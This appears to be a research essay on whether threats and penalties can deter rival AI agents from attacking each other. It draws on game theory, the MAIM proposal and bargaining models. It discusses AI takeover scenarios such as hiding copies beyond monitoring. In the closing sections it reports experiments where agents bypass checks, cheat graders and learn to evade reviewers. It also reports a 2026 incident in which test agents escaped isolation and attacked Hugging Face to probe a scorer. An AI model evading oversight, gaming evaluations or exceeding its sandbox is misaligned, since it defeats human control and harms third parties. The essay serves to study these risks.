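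Computer security experts have long spoken of a "defender's dilemma", in which a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success. But the attacker may have to complete many steps unnoticed, and the defender needs to notice only one. The security experts Richard Bejtlich and David Bianco have both named this problem. Bejtlich called it the "intruder's dilemma" in 2009, and Bianco called it the "attacker's dilemma".

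The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps. A defender with an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each step would notice an attack of that length 81 per cent of the time, and one with a 1 per cent chance would notice it 28 per cent of the time. If an attacker found one blind spot that covered every step, the number of steps would make no difference.

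An argument published in 2026 extends the attacker's dilemma to rivals in general. It holds that rivals can keep the peace without a dominant power, even when attacking is easier than defending, if attacks are likely enough to come to light and attackers lose enough as a result. Many people assume that a dominant power is necessary in that case. Larger attacks are easier to notice, and they often involve more people, any of whom might expose them, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes. Defenders can also keep their detection methods secret, so that an attacker never knows how likely it is to be caught.

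Some of this applies to AI agents. Disabling B everywhere would take a large operation, which B and others would have many chances to notice. But A could use thousands of copies of itself instead of human accomplices, and those copies might be much less likely to inform on it. Detection also has to come early enough. If B's allies discovered the attack only after A had disabled B and taken over its machines, they would have to punish a stronger opponent.

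People often reply that these arguments fail once superintelligence arrives. A superintelligent agent might move some of its assets underground or into space, where its rivals couldn't monitor them, and build up strength there until it had a weapon nobody had foreseen. It might not care much about retaliation that couldn't reach its backups. Suppose A has 50 points to lose and hides a copy that would still be worth 30 points to it after the worst possible retaliation. A then loses at most 20 points if its attack fails, so if success would gain it 50, the threat of retaliation deters it only when its chance of success is 29 per cent or less.

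B could hide assets too, which would make it harder to destroy and keep its means of retaliation safe. Much depends on who can hide first. If a leader hid its backups a month before B could, then for that month it would be much harder to punish than B would be to attack. Visible agents might therefore agree to stop anyone from building superintelligence, if they could still monitor each other well enough to enforce the agreement.

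### Threatening sabotage before the race is over

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each state can therefore expect others to sabotage its project before it succeeds, which should discourage it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

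Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be relatively easy. Well-placed insiders or coerced employees could tamper with a model or its training data, hackers could attack the cooling systems of data centres, and missiles could destroy the buildings. Putting data centres deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To prevent misunderstandings, they want states to set out an escalation ladder that goes from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and to make it common knowledge that they are willing to climb it. They also recommend inspections and remote sites for data centres.

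Sabotage under MAIM comes before the harm it is meant to prevent. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that it therefore doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution, since the prospect of sabotage may deter a project even if nobody can trace the saboteur. The same applies to AI agents. If B and others can disrupt A's preparations, they don't have to survive A's attack first or prove to anyone what A was planning. But they do have to recognise the preparations, and if the sabotage is anonymous, A could strike back at the wrong agent.

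The main difficulty critics raise is recognising the danger in time. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could advance in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing, and might also conceal its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that "intelligence recursion", when a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation without human help, is a usable red line. They expect the process to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and this seems to deter attackers even though it is unclear exactly which attacks would qualify.

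An attempt by one AI agent, A, to disable another, B, is a clearer red line than gradual progress in AI research. But if the attack is likely to succeed, B can't safely wait for it. B would have to set its red line at an earlier sign, such as A searching for flaws in B's software or acquiring a lot of new computing power, and A could have innocent reasons for either. A vague threat might make A cautious about both, but it might also leave A unsure whether B would leave it alone if A held back.

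Inspections could help distinguish innocent activity from preparations for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, and that AI systems could carry them out without revealing secrets. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't observe, so it needs the inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to secure them. The essay proposes drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to monitor. Rival AI agents could likewise monitor each other's chips and electricity supplies, and might learn more from them than from code that could be fake.

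The threat of sabotage may also not be believed because the target can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation would show that the saboteur was serious while leaving room for negotiation. Between AI agents, though, the saboteur would often be the laggard, and A could respond to the first minor act of sabotage with a full attack.

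In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will turn to sabotage, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. These are one person's judgements about two governments, and he treats the probabilities as largely independent. We can't infer from them how likely AI agents are to deter each other.

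MIRI's essay also questions whether sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay may not be enough for a state that wants to prevent a rival from ever building superintelligence, but a laggard may need only a short one. Suppose A needs 30 days to prepare its attack, while B is 20 days behind and needs 15 days to prepare its defence. B would be ready on day 35, five days too late, but would survive if sabotage delayed A by a week without delaying B.

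## Why an agent might attack despite the penalty

A laggard that sabotages the leader to gain time also gives the leader a reason to strike at once. Even without sabotage, an agent may strike first because it can't be sure its rival will hold back. The formula for the failure penalty treats the value of not attacking (N) as guaranteed. If B might attack first, A may not receive that value, and a penalty that looked large enough may no longer deter it. The utilities, probabilities and preparation times in this section are again illustrations, not estimates.

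### Attacking out of fear

Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. This kind of attack is called pre-emption.

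Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to A, peace is worth 50 and destruction is worth 0, and A's attack has a 50 per cent chance of success. If A is sure that B will leave it alone, a penalty of 50 is enough to deter it. Now suppose A sees a 30 per cent chance that B will strike first and destroy it. Waiting is then worth only 0.7 × 50 = 35. For attacking to be worth no more than that, failure would have to be worth −30, which is 80 points below the original 50. If q is the chance that B strikes first, the penalty needed is:

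L ≥ (p(V − N) + qN)/(1 − p)

But failure can't be worth −30 if destruction, at 0, is the worst that can happen to A. Even if a failed attack meant certain destruction, attacking would be worth 50 points and waiting 35, so A would attack. The threat of destruction now deters A only if an attack's chance of success is 35 per cent or less. If A didn't fear B, the threat would deter it at any chance of success up to 50 per cent.

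Fear can also start a war that neither side wants. Suppose victory is worth 100 to each of two agents, A and B, peace 50 and destruction 0. Each has a 40 per cent chance of winning if it attacks and expects to be destroyed if it fails. Attacking is therefore worth 40, so both prefer peace. A would attack only if it thought B was more than 20 per cent likely to strike first. A sees a 10 per cent chance that B wants to attack whatever A does, which alone would not make A attack. But A also sees a further 15 per cent chance that B will strike because it is afraid of A. The total of 25 per cent reduces the value of waiting to 37.5, so A attacks, as B feared, even though A would have left a peaceful rival alone.

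A penalty on A can therefore protect peace in two ways, by deterring A and by reassuring B. Saklakov proves a related result, that peace between an AI and the humans who control it can last only if trying to seize control would leave the AI worse off. Otherwise, humans who foresee the attempt will try to shut the AI down first. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that each side knows the other's incentives. Attacks between A and B can fail, so a failure penalty could make attacking the worse choice for A, but it would reassure B only if B knew about it.

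### Why more destructive weapons can make war likelier

Some penalties increase fear instead of reducing it. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008; journal version 2010) models two armed groups that decide in each period whether to attack, with peace lasting until one does. A group does better by striking first than when both strike at once, and either is better than suffering a surprise attack.

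In this model, a group can have two motives for war. The predatory motive is what it gains by attacking an opponent that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive motive is what it gains by attacking, instead of waiting, when its opponent is about to attack. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters. In that case, more destructive weapons always help keep the peace, because they make attacking less attractive.

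Chassang and Padró i Miquel then give the groups slightly different estimates of what peace is worth. A group that is indifferent between attacking and holding back thinks its opponent's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it expects an attack with a probability of about one half. However small the differences, peace between equals now lasts only if holding back is the better response to an opponent that is equally likely to attack or hold back.

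The table applies this test to A and B, with lasting peace worth 50 points to each. The last two columns give A's average payoff when B is equally likely to attack or hold back.

| Weapons | A strikes a peaceful B | Both strike | B strikes a peaceful A | Average if A attacks | Average if A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40 | 25 | 18 | 32.5 | 34 |
| Medium | 36 | 18 | 0 | 27 | 25 |
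| Very heavy | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 25 |

When agents move from light to medium weapons, a first strike becomes slightly less rewarding, but a surprise attack becomes much worse for the victim. An agent is then more afraid to wait, and peace breaks down. With very heavy weapons, even a successful first strike is ruinous for the attacker, so peace returns. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that nuclear weapons may deter for this reason, while semi-automatic guns may be destabilising.

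The possible penalties for a failed attack affect the victim differently. Sanctions make attacking worse for the attacker and leave the victim's position unchanged. A long war, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also count as a penalty, hurts both sides. If such a war would hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, the prospect of one could make both agents quicker to strike.

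Unequal strength can help keep the peace when each side is unsure of the other. The stronger side has little to fear, and the weaker side gains little by striking first, though it still needs enough weapons to deter an attack. So two evenly matched agents may be more dangerous to each other than a leader and a laggard a moderate distance apart, even though in the timing model a longer lag only helps the leader.

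Outside help for the victim also reduces the pressure to strike first. Suppose other agents keep copies of B and A and would restore either after an attack. If this raised the victim's payoff from 0 to 10 in the medium row, holding back would be worth 30 on average, more than the 27 from attacking. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that a promise of help can work even if it arrives late. But if both sides knew exactly what to expect, late help would make war more likely, because it would spare the attacker part of a long conflict.

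*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds that making conflict more damaging can make it either more or less likely. If conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage, an agent becomes more willing to attack when it expects its rival to attack. Otherwise, that expectation makes it more willing to back down. Reassuring a rival calms it if it would attack out of fear, but may embolden it if fear was holding it back. Reassurance may be especially important between AI agents, because a cyberattack that could disable an unprepared agent within minutes would give whoever struck first a very large advantage.

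### Not knowing who is ahead

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect fear of attack to have a more peaceful effect, because an agent that doesn't know whether it is the leader or the laggard will tend to defend itself instead of attacking. For example, agent A may be certain that six months separate it from agent B but only 50 per cent confident that it is ahead. A is then less confident that its own attack would succeed, since a laggard's attack rarely does. It also has more reason to expect an attack from B, which makes a defence more valuable. They therefore propose keeping agents uncertain about whether they are ahead or behind.

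Whether A should defend depends on whether its defence would be ready in time. Suppose an attack takes 40 days to prepare and a defence takes 30, one agent is five days ahead of the other, and A expects B to attack. If A attacks, it gets 100 points if it leads, because B has no defence, and 0 if it lags, because B strikes first. If A defends, it is ready in time either way and gets 48, the value of a successful defence in the earlier example. A therefore attacks only if it thinks its chance of leading is above 48 per cent. With three agents and no information about their order, that chance would be only one in three.

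If the gap is 20 days, a laggard's defence comes too late, so defending saves A only if A leads. In that case, attacking would be worth about twice as much. If A expects B to attack, A therefore does better by attacking, however unsure it is whether it leads. The same is true for any gap if defence takes longer than attack, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect. Uncertainty about who leads thus discourages attack most when defences are quick, which is also when a laggard is most likely to survive anyway.

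If A expects B to defend, a penalty for failure can make A's uncertainty about who leads a stronger deterrent. With the 20-day gap, A's attack on a defended B succeeds if A leads and fails if A lags. If failure is nearly as good for A as peace, A has little to lose by attacking. If failure means destruction, A attacks only if it is more than 48 per cent sure that it leads.

An agent may also defend itself so that it can attack more safely later. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note in a separate paper that defensive weapons limit the other side's ability to retaliate. Once A's defence is complete, B can do less to punish a failed attack, and the penalty shrinks to whatever other agents would impose. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's one-round models leave out this possibility.

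Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose withholding information about rivals' capabilities from AI agents. This conflicts with a standard finding in political science that wars often happen because each side has private information about its own strength. They reply that information prevents wars by helping rivals reach a bargain, which they assume their agents can't do. If an agent can't make a deal with a rival, learning that the rival is weak only encourages the agent to attack.

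### What a bargain could achieve

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to its outcome without fighting. Even if a state may gain more from war than it loses, an explanation still has to show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred.

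Suppose agents A and B dispute computing power worth 1 in total. A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. If a failure penalty reduced A's expected gain from war by another 0.2, to 0.3, any deal that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7 would be better for both.

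A's attack fails only 40 per cent of the time, so the penalty for failure must be 0.5 to produce an average loss of 0.2. A already gets none of the disputed computing power if it loses the war, so the penalty has to come from something else it values, such as its trade with other agents. The penalty also improves B's bargaining position, because B can now offer A as little as 0.3. A may accept such a deal rather than attack, but it would then have more reason to look for a way to escape the penalty.

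Fearon considers three reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. He finds the last reason less convincing, because states can usually compensate each other, link several issues or take turns. Computing power is easy to divide, but two AI agents might each want a future that leaves no room for the other's goals.

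Private information can rule out any deal. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A wants at least 0.7 and B will offer at most 0.6, so they fight. The failure penalty of 0.5 would lower A's expected value of war by only 0.1, because A thinks it has just a 0.2 chance of losing. That would be barely enough for A to accept 0.6, and if A were any more confident, they would still fight.

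Agent A could tell agent B how strong it is, but a weaker agent would say the same thing to get a better deal. A could prove its strength by revealing a flaw in B's software, but B could then fix the flaw, which would weaken A. Withholding information from both agents might make A less confident, but it could also leave their estimates too far apart for any deal.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise this problem for states in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two states might both think they had a good chance of winning. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

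Goldstein thinks AI and humanity would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. They have never fought before, they may analyse evidence very differently, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from benchmark scores. Humans may also be overconfident and may not realise that they could bargain with an AI. Two AI agents would probably understand each other better, because they would act at similar speeds, have similar weaknesses and perhaps share an underlying model. But they would have no record of past wars either, and each would still have a reason to bluff.

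*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether war breaks out in a particular case. If that is right, we can estimate how a penalty changes the odds of war, but we can't predict whether it will prevent a particular war.

### When today's deal won't hold tomorrow

A and B can agree about their strength today and still fight if they expect it to change. Suppose the disputed computing power produces 1 unit of value a year for ten years. The winner of a war gets all ten units, and each side loses 0.5 units by fighting. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war this year, so A can expect 5.5 units from war and B can expect 3.5. Both would prefer splitting the ten units six to four over fighting.

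But suppose B is catching up, and from next year A's chance of winning will be only 0.2. B could then expect 0.8 × 9 − 0.5 = 6.7 of the remaining nine units from war, so it would leave A no more than 2.3. Even if B gave A everything this year, A would get only 3.3 units in total, which is less than it can expect from attacking now, so it attacks. B would promise A more, but once B was stronger it would have a reason to break its promise.

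In a preventive war, a declining power attacks because it fears its rival's future strength, whereas a pre-emptive attack is driven by fear of an imminent one. Fearon argues that the rival's growth alone doesn't explain preventive war, because the rival wants to avoid fighting while it is weak and so has every reason to offer concessions. But it can't commit itself to remaining generous once it is stronger.

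To deter A in this example, a penalty would have to lower its expected value of war from 5.5 units to 3.3. Since the penalty applies only when A's attack fails, which happens 40 per cent of the time, it would have to be 5.5 units, on top of the ten that A loses by failing. An agent whose whole future depends on the dispute would have far less than that left to lose after a failed attack.

A smaller shift is easier to get through without war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.55 and then stayed there, B could expect 3.55 of the last nine units from war, so it would accept a deal that left A up to 5.45. If A also received all of this year's unit, it could get up to 6.45 units without fighting. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational rivals can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, so sudden ones may be the most dangerous.

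Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading agent, A, to keep or increase its advantage, which makes it hard for B to bargain for peace. B has no reason to make concessions if A will still want to attack afterwards, and concessions may make B easier to defeat. Suppose A has three units of computing power to B's two, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total. If B gives A one unit in exchange for peace, A's chance rises from 60 to 80 per cent. They think A might keep such a bargain if trade with B were valuable enough, or if A's designers had given it a basic drive to tell the truth and honour agreements. In the second case, A would no longer be purely an expected-utility maximiser.

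Goldstein applies the same reasoning to war between AI and humanity. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. Humans could expect to become weaker relative to AI, so they might attack early, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first. Israel had a similar motive for attacking early when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could develop nuclear weapons.

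Some of the most obvious compromises between AI and humanity would shift power between them. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and humans who allowed an AI to improve itself would become weaker relative to it. Goldstein therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. Two AI agents might argue over which of them may improve itself, but an equal cap on both would not necessarily favour either.

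The balance between AI agents changes only if one improves faster than the other, whereas almost any AI progress shifts the balance between agents and humans. If A and B both became ten times more capable, they might have no new reason to attack each other. But one could still overtake the other abruptly. If the lead changed as often as it has among public models since 2024, each leader might want to strike before losing it. Each might also want rules that protected whichever agent was behind, since it would soon need that protection itself.

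Two AI agents may also be better able than an AI and humans to keep a war limited once an attack has failed. Schelling observed that enemies often stop at an obvious line, such as a river, a border or the use of nuclear weapons, without negotiating it. Goldstein argues that AI and humans may lack such lines, because an AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Two AI agents would be more alike, and each could leave the other's backup copies alone. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the enemy is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too.

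### Losses that everyone shares

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan (2025) argues that even terrible consequences fail to deter rivals from conflict when the same catastrophe would befall everyone. In his model, two developers or states race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy wins nearly everything if its system is safe, but both suffer equally if it is unsafe.

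Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, deploying uses up 10 and has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would lose each side 500. The first to deploy can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 500 − 10 = −150. The other gets none of the prize but faces the same risk, so it can expect −200. If a developer thinks its rival is about to deploy, it does 50 points better by deploying first, even though it still expects to lose. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this difference, because it affects both sides equally. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the two figures would be −1,950 and −2,000, still 50 points apart.

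A worse catastrophe can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a developer gives its own system a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 60 per cent. Its advantage from going first is 110 points with the smaller catastrophe and 560 with the larger one. Two developers that worry about safety and distrust each other's precautions could therefore race faster than two that don't care about safety.

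The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. If neither deployed, both would get 0, far better than −150. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 by modelling the choice before a race begins. In their model, both sides can keep to safe development if the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. So a terrible shared outcome can deter both sides, but only while each believes that its own restraint might prevent it.

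The same applies to a war between A and B, although Tan's model is about developers deploying AI, not AI agents attacking each other. Suppose each agent would lose 30 points in a war from damage to shared power grids and data centres, whoever started it. If A thinks B is 30 per cent likely to attack, A already expects to lose 9 points if it waits, so attacking adds 21 to its expected loss. If A thinks B is 90 per cent likely to attack, attacking adds only 3. Shared damage therefore deters least in a crisis, when each side expects the other to strike.

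A 30-point penalty that falls only on whoever attacks first doesn't cancel in this way. A can avoid it by waiting, however likely B is to attack, as long as others can tell who started the war. This is a reason to rely more on sanctions against the attacker than on the prospect of a war that ruins both sides.

Tan finds the same difference when only the developer that deploys an unsafe system has to pay. In the example, a developer without liability races to deploy once the prize exceeds about 17. A liability of 100 raises that threshold to about 83, and a liability of 500 raises it to 350. The liability would have to be twice each developer's loss in a catastrophe to align private incentives with the developers' joint interest. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller amounts would still help.

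Since nobody could collect the money after such a catastrophe, he wants developers to hand it over beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. AI agents could similarly deposit money or computing power with a third party and lose it if they attacked. The third party would already hold the deposit, so it wouldn't have to take anything from a victorious attacker, but it would have to be strong enough to keep the deposit from A after A had disabled B.

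Tan warns that a developer might willingly forfeit its deposit if losing the race meant losing everything, so he also recommends sharing the prize. If the second developer were guaranteed a quarter of it, the figure of 17 would double to about 33. With equal shares, no prize would be large enough to make going first worthwhile. Guaranteeing a share to whichever of A and B fell behind would make winning less important, much as a more valuable peace would.

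Monitoring can either slow this kind of race or speed it up. Tan expects a leader to slow down and work on safety if it can see that its rival is far behind. But near the end of the race, a laggard that can see it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Likewise, B might attack hastily if it learnt that A would be ready to attack in a week. A could dissuade B by promising it a share of the gains, but B would have to trust A to keep that promise after A had won.

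## How language-model agents respond to threats and penalties

The calculations so far assume that an agent compares what it would gain from an attack with what it might lose. A series of simulated nuclear crises and a real cyberattack, both in 2026, help test this assumption for agents built on language models. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the cyberattack without anyone having asked them to.

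### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better nuclear forces and the other has a larger army. The seven scenarios include a dispute that nervous allies are watching, a race for rare minerals and a feared first strike.

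On each turn, each model announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Whichever model took the more extreme action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Fighting also used up both sides' forces. Each nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model intended.

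These rules favour escalation. Suppose A launches a limited nuclear strike, which has a value of 450. If B does the same, it loses no territory. If B continues a conventional offensive (80), it falls short by 370, and if it pulls its troops back to where they started (0), it falls short by 450. B therefore loses the most territory by withdrawing, which is what A's threat is supposed to make it do. Only a very large penalty for fighting on could make holding back the better choice.

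### Why so few threats worked

The models took 268 nuclear-level actions, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. The category starts at announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives a de-escalation rate of 18 per cent in his main text and 14 per cent (four of 28 cases) in an appendix. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of them.

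These figures may understate how well the threats deterred. A threat meant to stop an opponent from going further has succeeded if the opponent stays where it is, but Payne counts that as a failure. He is measuring compellence, which requires the opponent to reverse something it is already doing.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If that rate were 10 per cent, nuclear actions would have made de-escalation two and a half times as likely, but if it were 40 per cent, they would have made it less likely.

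Payne attributes the few successes to the threatening model having already shown that it would act. Having the stronger nuclear force achieved little. This fits the idea that a threat deters only if its target believes it, but Payne's numbers support that idea only weakly. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to back them up. Claude made 34 and matched its actions to its words more closely. Yet opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. After actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, they de-escalated in two of seven cases for GPT-5.2, one of nine for Gemini and one of 12 for Claude. These cases are too few to show much about why some threats worked.

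The rules also meant that a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

Claude's threats were also a poor guide to its actions at middle levels of conflict, where it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. At low levels, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Opponents in middle-level conflicts therefore had less reason to back down, since they couldn't count on Claude to stop where it had said it would.

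### When restraint invited escalation

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in games without a deadline. It usually announced restraint and then showed it. Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 51 per cent of the time, more often than they did for either of the other models, but they had learnt to expect that it wouldn't retaliate strongly, so they escalated. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, even though it had the larger share of nuclear power.

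In one of these games, Claude had already used a tactical nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond to further advances with "appropriate measures", but only signalled that it might use nuclear weapons itself. Claude took this as a chance to break GPT-5.2's resolve. A developer that trains an agent to be peaceful may also show every rival that a failed attack on the agent will go unpunished, unless the agent has strong defences or allies that will punish the attacker.

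GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and crossed the threshold of a limited nuclear strike in all eight. In the race for minerals, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that the alternative to escalating was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

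An expected-utility maximiser would do much the same. When an agent is losing on the last turn of a game, the value of not attacking (N) is close to zero, so even the threat of destruction can hardly deter it. Its opponent also has no later turn in which to retaliate.

The deadlines came with different scenarios, however, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. In the scenario where each side fears a first strike, the models are told that whoever hesitates faces total annihilation. The wording of another scenario includes the statement that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national destruction. GPT-5.2 may have been weighing its prospects or responding to the urgent wording. Either would matter in practice, but only the first would support the assumption that agents weigh gains against losses.

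GPT-5.2 kept some of its restraint under pressure. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a slightly less extreme choice. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's reluctance comes from training in which people reward the answers they prefer, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, such training can raise a model's threshold for attacking without ruling out an attack.

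No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. This suggests that the models might not strike the kind of bargain that could prevent a war, but the scenarios gave them strong reasons not to concede. In one, they were told that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that it would set off challenges around the world.

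The models were also playing characters. Their instructions described one leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and Gemini, in that role, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but the setting may still have made all of them more warlike.

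Models faced no consequences for losing Payne's war games, so their responses to threats against an imaginary country's cities may tell us little about how an agent would respond to a threat to delete its own copies. Twenty-one games are also too few to settle much. Claude's single game against itself reached nuclear weapons by turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The models in both games found each other credible, so Payne's conclusion that credibility can speed up a war depends on what each model expected the other to do.

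### Retaliation and audits in other experiments

Concern about escalation goes back to older models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

A 2025 study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros comes closer to testing punishment. As Payne summarises it, they entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other, and a victim can retaliate in the next round. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited players that kept cooperating and retaliated against those that didn't. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile players. Gemini's behaviour is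 roughly what deterrence theory would predict for a self-interested agent, since it mainly exploited others when they didn't punish it.

Other researchers have studied what happens when agents face rules and audits. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, describes several of these experiments:

- Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared telling agents not to collude with publishing a set of rules and enforcing it while the agents ran. Enforcement suppressed collusion and the instruction alone did not.
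- Shi, Zhang and Yang gave pairs of agents a checking procedure that conflicted with their reward. The agents bypassed it in 94 per cent of runs, and more capable models got there faster.
- Huang and colleagues found that AI research agents cheated on 30 per cent of open-ended tasks without any prompting. Agents that learnt how a reviewer had caught them were more likely to evade the next review.
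- Paglieri and colleagues watched a way of cheating a grading system spread among a hundred agents that shared the same infrastructure, while agents that weren't cheating audited the others.

The first result is encouraging for deterrence, although enforcement can work by blocking a forbidden action as well as by penalising it. The third is worrying because, if A learns from being caught how to avoid being caught again, each punishment makes the next one less likely, and the penalty has to grow to compensate. The fourth suggests that some agents will police their peers, which collective punishment would require, but cheating spread anyway. All four experiments concern cheating or collusion, and an agent that cheats on a test might still refuse to try to destroy a rival.

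### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Two METR employees wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI systems can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To pass, an agent had to retrieve data proving it had broken into a practice target. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

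Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't allow a break-in. They soon found another way to work out the data they had to submit. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would check their method and disqualify them for taking a shortcut. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Graber cites the review's breakdown of motives for the 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour, some of which may have had several. Of these agents, 97 were trying to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were trying to get a solution or examples of earlier attempts, 25 were following another agent's direct assignment and 21 were trying to help their peers.

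The agents were right about the published test but wrong about the version OpenAI was running. That version didn't check how they had obtained their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

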